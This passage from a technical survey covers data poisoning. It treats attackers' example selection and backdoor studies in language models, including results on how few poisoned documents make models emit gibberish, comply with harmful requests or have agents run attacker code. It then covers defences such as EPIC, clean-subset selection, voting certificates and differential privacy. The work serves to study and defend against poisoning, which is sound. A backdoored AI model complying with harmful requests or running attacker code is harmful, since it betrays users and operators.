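Muhamed and colleagues prove that ranking examples by their individual effects can fail badly, even when those effects are known exactly. Suppose an attacker can choose four examples from four of type A, worth 1 each, and four of type B, worth 0.9 each, and every pair of B examples adds a bonus of 1. A ranking selects the A examples, for a total of 4. The B examples are worth 3.6 plus six bonuses, or 9.6. Greedy selection also picks the A examples, for the same reason that it missed the pairs in the three-neighbour attack. It did better in the experiments, evidently because the real interactions were more favourable to it.

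Searching harder for a high influence score can even make the attack less successful. In a test on a smaller model, enlarging the pool from 900 to 50,000 candidates raised the TRAK scores of the selected sets but lowered the best success rate among the top ten sets from 36% to 16%. The search selects some candidates from a large pool whose scores are high only because the estimate is wrong.

### Small runs near the edge of failure

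Muhamed and colleagues deliberately used the smallest number of poisons that had a noticeable effect, because the choice of examples should matter most there. With more poison, many of the sets that failed might have worked. The three main settings used only 100 or 200 clean examples. Choice still mattered in larger runs with about 1,000 clean examples, where the best refusal set reached 80% and random sets averaged 20%.

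Most runs used all the training data in every step, which makes the results repeatable. Ordinary fine-tuning uses small random batches, and with these the results varied substantially between random seeds, though the researchers' selected sets still did better on average than the influence-based ones. Doubling the clean data reduced success to 0% when each step used all the data, but some small-batch runs still reached up to 71%. The success rate from one run can therefore be a poor guide to how the same poison would do in another.

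### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

In a much larger study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied the number of poisoned examples rather than which examples were chosen. They tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned examples when a model trains on more data. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models trained on proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Models of the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double the usual amount.

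Souly and colleagues scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text and trained every configuration with three random seeds. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents and succeeded at every size with 250. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the poison's smaller share of the text.

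In the graphs Anthropic published with the study, the trigger did little to the two largest models until they had been trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. Its effect then rose steeply and levelled off somewhere between 200 and 300 documents.

Later experiments support a threshold in the number of poisoned examples, but the threshold depends on the attack. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts it at about 50 for a fine-tuning attack that makes models comply with harmful requests, with little difference between training sets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a four-billion-parameter agent. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the backdoor took hold, but not how strong it was.

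Model size can also matter. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make command-line agents run an attacker's code. They pretrained three sizes of model on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained each on clean data to act as an agent. With one kind of trigger, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 13% of prompts for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. With another, the largest reached only about 10%. The way the researchers wrote the poisoned documents also made a large difference, so the number of documents alone does not predict the outcome.

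That 0.1% is about 240 times as much text as the 250 documents in the gibberish attack. The largest model still showed some effect at 0.0005%, close to the amount in those 250 documents, but this result comes from a single training run.

### What a threshold does to diminishing returns

If poisoned examples are interchangeable, the objective depends only on their number. If it also has a threshold, it is not submodular, because the examples that cross the threshold add more to the objective than earlier ones did.

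Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, and fitted a formula to the results. For β poisoned examples in a training set of n,

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β).

| Poisoned examples | Success, 1,000 training examples | Success, 100,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
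| 30 | 80% | 76% |
| 40 | 85% | 84% |

The second ten poisoned examples add more than the first ten, but after that, additional examples add less and less. Using a hundred times as much data makes little difference except near the steep part of the curve.

The submodularity ratio measures how much the early part of the curve weakens the greedy guarantee. According to the formula, one poisoned example among 1,000 raises success by about 0.14 percentage points. The individual gains from 20 such examples therefore sum to about 3 points, but adding all 20 together raises success by 61 points. This puts the ratio below 0.05, so the guarantee for greedy selection is less than 5% of the best possible result. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas fit similarly well, so these figures are rough.

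Losing the guarantee doesn't necessarily hurt the attacker. If the examples are interchangeable, all sets of 20 are equally good, so greedy selection can't choose badly. It can choose badly when the examples differ and the attacker has barely enough of them, as in the experiments by Muhamed and colleagues.

In experiments that resumed the pretraining of an existing model, Souly and colleagues found that the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch. They suggest that the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. If so, poisoned examples can build on one another when they are spread across batches, but are partly redundant within the same batch.

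### Poison that needs clean data

Poisoned examples can also be complementary to clean ones. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 number sequences. Each request contained a trigger, and the answers contained only numbers. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these examples never answered in German. When 100,000 ordinary number sequences without the trigger were added to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when the trigger was present and never without it. Training on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps had no effect.

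They found the same pattern in a small image classifier. Its backdoor worked on 9.8% of test digits from classes the attacker had not poisoned. This rose to 60.5% when they added correctly labelled, trigger-free images from the poisoned classes.

Their explanation uses ridge regression with one feature for the task and another for the trigger. In the poisoned data the two always occur together, so the learner can't tell which one goes with the unwanted behaviour. The regularizer favours the task, because its feature is larger and needs a smaller weight. Clean examples show the task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the behaviour that the trigger produces is

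L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1, and a and c describe how strongly the regularizer holds down the weights of the task and the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 3% with 5,000 poisoned examples alone and about 76% when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added.

However, the formula doesn't explain the threshold. For a fixed amount of clean data, L has diminishing returns in n_p from the first poisoned example. In the experiments, the model needed about 500 poisoned examples to learn the behaviour, even with 100,000 clean ones.

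Clean data made little difference in the study by Souly and colleagues, strengthened the attack in the one by Clarke and colleagues, and sometimes defeated it in the experiments by Muhamed and colleagues. The contents of the clean data may explain part of the difference. The Llama fine-tuning sets in the study by Souly and colleagues always contained equal numbers of poisoned examples and refusals of harmful requests without the trigger, so they already had the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add. The same poisoned examples can fail with one clean set and work with another, so an attacker who doesn't know the clean data can't be sure which examples to choose.

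## What the same mathematics gives defenders

Defenders have the training data and know the learner, so they can run an attack themselves and measure the damage. In general, this tests only one attack, and a more damaging one may exist. But if the attacker's objective is monotone and submodular, the result of a greedy attack puts an upper bound on the damage any other attack of the same kind can do.

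When every change uses the same amount of the attacker's budget, greedy selection reaches at least 63% of the best value, so the best attack achieves at most 1/0.632, or about 1.58, times as much as the greedy one. When changes use different amounts, the usual version of greedy selection, which also considers the best single item, reaches at least 42.9%, so the best attack achieves at most about 2.33 times as much.

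### A tighter limit

These multiples hold for every submodular objective, including the worst case, so defenders can often get a tighter upper limit from their own data. The first step of the greedy proof shows that no set of k changes can be worth more than f(S), the value of the greedy set S, plus the sum of the k largest marginal gains from adding a single change to S. Finding those gains takes one more round of greedy selection.

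In the example with three candidates on a line, the attacker adds two of the points 2, 3 and 6. Greedy selection may choose 3 and 6, which capture a length of 5.5. The remaining candidate, 2, would add 0.5, so no pair can capture more than 6, and the best pair captures exactly 6. Multiplying 5.5 by 1.58 gives a limit of 8.7, which is useless because the whole line is only 8 long.

The proof holds for any set S, so the defender can compute the limit for several sets and keep the lowest. If some changes use more of the attacker's budget than others, the defender replaces the sum of the k largest gains with the largest total gain that fits within the whole budget, allowing fractional changes.

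### What the limit assumes

The limit of 6 holds only for attackers who follow the rules of the example:

- They choose from the defender's pool. Attackers who can add positives at 0.5 and 7.5 capture everything from 0.25 to 7.75, a length of 7.5.
- They only add positive examples. Attackers who delete the negative at 8 and add a positive at 2 capture everything from 1 to 8, also with two changes.
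- They face a one-nearest-neighbour learner. With three neighbours, the formula can be badly wrong. In the earlier example of poisons that work only in pairs, greedy selection leaves no candidate with any gain of its own, so the formula gives a limit of 40 changed predictions, but the best attack changes 2,000.

The defender could correct the formula by dividing the remaining gains by a lower bound on the submodularity ratio. In the three-neighbour case the ratio is zero, so the corrected formula gives no limit.

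Mei and Zhu drew their pool from real images of handwritten digits, so the limit of about 6% of digit predictions doesn't cover images that an attacker designs from scratch.

The calculation also starts from the data the defender has now. If those data already contain poison, the defender needs to know how much removing examples could change the predictions. Even for a one-nearest-neighbour learner, removing two examples together can have more effect than the sum of removing each alone, so the greedy limit doesn't apply.

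Finally, the objective has to measure real damage. A defender can compute the highest possible label-flipping gain exactly, but the learner's predictions may change while that gain is still low. Sato and colleagues' bound for learned indexes avoids this problem because it applies to the retrained model's actual error.

### Asking people to check likely targets

In their AAAI paper, Mei and Zhu suggest a less formal use of the attacker's calculation, in which the defender works out which parts of the data the best attack would change and asks human analysts to check them. In their spam experiment, these would be legitimate emails that use "credit" unusually often, and in their wine experiment, good wines with very high alcohol values.

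Mei and Zhu contrast this with robust learning, which assumes the training data are clean and prepares a model for inputs corrupted after training. If the training data are already poisoned, robust learning still takes them as correct and guards against further corruption, which probably makes the model worse.

Inspection's weakness is that analysts have to know the attacker's goal. In the earlier label-flipping table, flipping the spam message that contains only "buy" is worthless to an attacker who wants to lower the weight of "watch", but it is the most valuable of the five flips to one who wants to lower the weight of "buy" to −2.5. Analysts who prepare for every possible goal may end up checking most of the data.

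Defenders also have to know what the attacker is trying to minimize. On the lake-ice data, analysts who look for extreme years would catch an attacker who minimizes the total number of altered days, but not one who minimizes squared changes.

Rerunning the attack to find suspicious labels also misleads a defender if an attacker has already flipped the most valuable ones. With the logistic loss, flipping a label reverses the sign of its gain, so the flipped examples now have the lowest gains, and the defender will send analysts to the examples the attacker left alone.

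### Dropping isolated examples

Greedy selection can also help clean the data. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) studies attackers who make small changes to about 1% of the training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen image. To succeed, training on the poisons has to push the model in nearly the same direction as training on the chosen image with the wrong label would. In one attack on a network trained from scratch, only 8% of the 500 poisons caused the success. The gradients of these effective poisons moved away from those of their own class and from one another.

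Their defence, EPIC, looks for examples with isolated gradients:

1. Train on all the data for a few epochs, or passes through the data.
2. In each class, greedily choose representatives whose gradients are close to those of the other examples.
3. Assign every example to its nearest representative, and drop each representative that has no other example assigned to it.
4. Continue training, and repeat the selection every few epochs.

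The second step maximizes a facility location function, as Wei's method does when choosing honest training data, so the 63% guarantee applies. That guarantee covers only how well the representatives match the data, so the method may still miss poisons or isolate clean examples. Yang and colleagues also prove, under assumptions about the loss, that dropping the isolated examples has a limited effect on how fast the training loss falls.

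EPIC was tested on CIFAR-10 against 100 data sets poisoned with gradient matching, which was the strongest attack of this kind at the time. The percentages after EPIC's name are the share of the data it chooses as representatives.

| Training method | Attack success | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45% | 95.0% |
| Spectral signatures, an earlier outlier filter | 10% | 93.0% |
| EPIC, 10% | 2.3% | 92.5% |
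| EPIC, 20% | 1.0% | 89.7% |
| EPIC, 30% | 0.7% | 87.1% |

Choosing more representatives isolates more examples, both poisoned and clean, which explains the loss of accuracy. Against an attack on networks in which only the last layer is retrained, EPIC lowered the success rate from 86% to 1% without reducing accuracy. It was less effective against a backdoor attack, lowering the success rate from 79% to 12% and reducing accuracy by six percentage points.

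### Keeping a clean subset

Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, reverse the attacker's problem by choosing a subset of training examples that are probably clean and training a new model on those alone. The subset only has to contain enough information for the model to learn its intended task, so the defender can discard many clean examples to reduce the risk of keeping poisoned ones.

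The method relies on how quickly networks learn backdoors. A trigger is an easy pattern to learn, so the model soon becomes confident about the poisoned examples while still unsure about many clean ones. The method adds up the model's uncertainty about each example over 40 epochs and keeps the examples with the highest totals. It also makes the model even less certain about the uncertain examples, which separates the two groups further.

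The defence was tested on CIFAR-10 against eight backdoor attacks, each of which poisoned 5% of the data. It kept about 55% of the examples, and for every attack, poisoned examples made up on average no more than 0.54% of this subset. The attacks' average success rate was 1.8%, and the highest was 5.7%. Accuracy was 94.4%, the same as without a defence, and the whole procedure took about as long as ordinary training. Each of the five earlier defences in the comparison let at least one attack succeed more than half the time.

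This method ranks examples by a score and doesn't use submodularity. Zhao and Wressnegger warn against selecting the clean subset for coverage, because a subset that covers the full data set is more likely to include poisons. EPIC's representatives have the same problem, but EPIC uses them to find examples to drop and never trains on them alone.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues point out that filters tuned to known attacks can fail against attackers who adapt to the filters. Other researchers therefore look for certificates, which are proofs that no attack of a stated kind and size can change a result by more than a stated amount.

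### Voting among separately trained models

A defender can get a certificate by splitting the training data into separate parts, training a model on each and letting the models vote. A poisoned example can affect only the model trained on its part. If 11 models vote 9 to 2, an attacker has to change four votes to reverse the result, so three poisoned examples can't change the outcome.

This certificate assumes that a single poisoned example is enough to change a model's vote. To use it against large attacks, the defender needs many models, so each trains on very little data. Dividing the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 among 1,000 models leaves 50 images for each.

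For label flips, Mohgaonkar and colleagues improve the certificate by calculating how many flips it takes to change each model's vote. If every model in the 9-to-2 vote takes 40 flips, the attacker needs 160 to change four votes and overturn the result. When the numbers differ, finding the fewest flips that would overturn the result is a version of the knapsack problem, which dynamic programming solves quickly because there are few models.

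Their tests used the very wide networks for which they can find the best label flips exactly. With one type of training on CIFAR-10, ten models withstood 219 flips on the median correctly classified image, and 1,000 models withstood 173. On MNIST, the medians were 356 flips for 12 models and 82 for 1,200.

Splitting the data may not help if the individual model is already robust. A single wide network trained on all of CIFAR-10 had predictions for some images certified against up to 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the labels. An earlier evaluation of voting certified no predictions beyond 500 flips. Mohgaonkar and colleagues call the accuracy of these strongly regularized networks on clean data competitive, though not necessarily the best possible. The certificates assume that the images are trustworthy, because all the models use features learned without labels from the full set of images.

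### Voting on the next token

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) apply voting to language models, with each model voting for the next token. A certificate for one token isn't enough, because changing an early token can alter everything after it.

Many changes to a text are harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker distinguish stability (an attacker can't change the output at all) from validity (an attacker can't produce a particular harmful output).

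Guaranteeing validity, meaning that the output is not harmful, can be much easier than guaranteeing that the output doesn't change. Suppose 100 models vote on the next token, with 51 votes for the first choice, 46 for the second, 3 for others and none for a harmful token. Moving three votes from the first choice to the second changes the output. To make the harmful token win, the attacker has to move 33 votes to it so that it overtakes both leaders. The attack that needs the fewest votes is greedy, always taking the next vote from whichever leader is ahead.

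With this method, Ghitu and Wicker certified the validity of an agent's tool calls against attackers who change up to 0.5% of the data set. In another test, they certified more than 90% of outputs as valid over 20 or more tokens against nine changed examples. Voting also lowered the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. The certificates were considerably stronger for ordinary supervised fine-tuning than for direct preference optimization.

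The main drawback is speed, because every model has to process the text. Fine-tuning only part of each model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantee. The certificates also cover only the data that the defender splits, so if all the models start from the same pretrained model, a backdoor in that model can affect every vote.

### Adding noise

Randomness can make a learner less sensitive to individual examples. In randomized smoothing against label flips, the defender flips each label at random with probability q before training, then uses the most common prediction across many such noisy training sets.

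If the attacker flips one label, the probability of any particular noisy training set changes by a factor of at most (1 − q)/q, which is 1.5 when q = 0.4. If the wrong prediction occurs for 1% of the noisy sets, nine adversarial flips can raise its probability to at most 0.01 × 1.5⁹ ≈ 38%, which is too low to change the majority prediction. Sharper calculations can certify robustness to more flips.

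The drawback is that with q = 0.4, about 40% of the learner's training labels are wrong even if nobody attacks. Less noise makes learning easier but increases the effect of each adversarial flip. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, the existing method also works only with linear classifiers.

Differential privacy, originally designed to protect people whose records are in the data, gives a similar guarantee for any kind of change to an example. A randomized learner is ε-differentially private if changing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. Designers usually achieve this by adding noise to the training objective, the gradients or the finished model.

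Ma, Zhu and Hsu, in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved what this implies for poisoning. If the attack loss is never negative, an attacker who changes k examples can't reduce its expected value below e^(−kε) times the original. Changing the examples one at a time shows why, because each change can lower the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. To divide the expected loss by τ, the attacker needs at least

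k ≥ (log τ)/ε

changes. With ε = 0.1, halving the loss takes at least seven changes, and cutting it to a tenth takes at least 24.

The protection weakens quickly as k grows. With ε = 0.1 and 50 changes, the theorem guarantees only that at least 0.7% of the original loss remains. Against 250 poisoned documents, the number that planted a backdoor in the study by Souly and colleagues, the guarantee would be practically useless. A common weaker form of differential privacy, which allows a small probability of exceeding the e^ε limit, doesn't rule out a loss of zero once the attacker can change enough examples.

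Ma and colleagues found that their attacks did less damage than the theorem allows. They take this as a sign that differential privacy protects learners better in practice than in theory. But they used heuristics to choose which examples to poison, so the gap may partly reflect weak attacks.

In CIFAR-10 tests by Yang and colleagues, differentially private training lowered the success of gradient matching from 45% to 2%, but it also lowered accuracy from 95% to 81%. EPIC achieved nearly the same protection with 92.5% accuracy, though without a proof that it would work against other attacks.

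### Tracking every possible training run

Defenders can also analyse ordinary training instead of replacing it. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) calculate a range for every weight that is certain to contain its value after any allowed attack. At each training step, they find the largest and smallest gradients that poisoned data could produce from any weights within the current ranges, and widen the ranges accordingly. When training ends, they look for the most harmful model within the final ranges. No allowed attack can produce a more harmful one.

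The analysis doesn't change training or reduce accuracy if the attacker can make only limited edits to each example. But if the attacker can add arbitrary examples, the learner has to clip its gradients, because otherwise one extreme example could have unlimited influence.

Suppose each batch has 100 examples, the learning rate is 0.1, and clipping keeps each example's gradient for a given weight between −1 and 1. Replacing one example can then shift that weight by up to 0.002 in one step. If the method allows for one replacement in every batch, the range of possible values for that weight extends by 2 in each direction after 1,000 steps. In practice the range grows faster, because uncertain weights make later gradients uncertain too. The method also assumes the worst poisons for each weight separately, although there may be no single set of poisons that is worst for all of them.

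The ranges can therefore become too wide to be useful. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that this happens within a few training steps, especially with more than two classes, and that researchers have tested the method only on small networks. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the exact calculation for very wide networks certified far more predictions.

### How much any defence can guarantee

Better certificates can't remove the threat completely. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, study attackers who see the training data and one test example, then corrupt a fraction η of the training data to get that example misclassified. They consider tasks that no available rule performs perfectly. For the best possible learner, the worst-case error above that of the best rule is about

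√(dη),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available rules can label in every possible way. With d = 10 and one corrupted example in 1,000, the extra error is on the order of 10 percentage points. If some available rule is perfect, the corresponding figure is about dη, or 1%.

The square root comes from a problem about predicting a biased coin. Without an attack, a good learner should nearly always predict heads when the probability of heads is √η above one half, and tails when it is √η below. Its behaviour must therefore change almost completely over a range of 2√η. An attacker can shift the apparent probability by η, so about 1/√η shifts cover the range. At least one of these shifts must change the learner's predictions by roughly √η on average, and an attacker can exploit the learner at that point.

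Only a randomized learner can reach this limit. If the learner is deterministic, an attacker can push its error close to 100% by poisoning even a small share of the training data. The learner in the proof picks a rule at random, with probabilities that fall exponentially as the rules' training errors rise, much like a standard method in differential privacy. Chornomaz and colleagues also show that a suitably designed learner keeps the same guarantee even if the attacker sees its random choices in advance.
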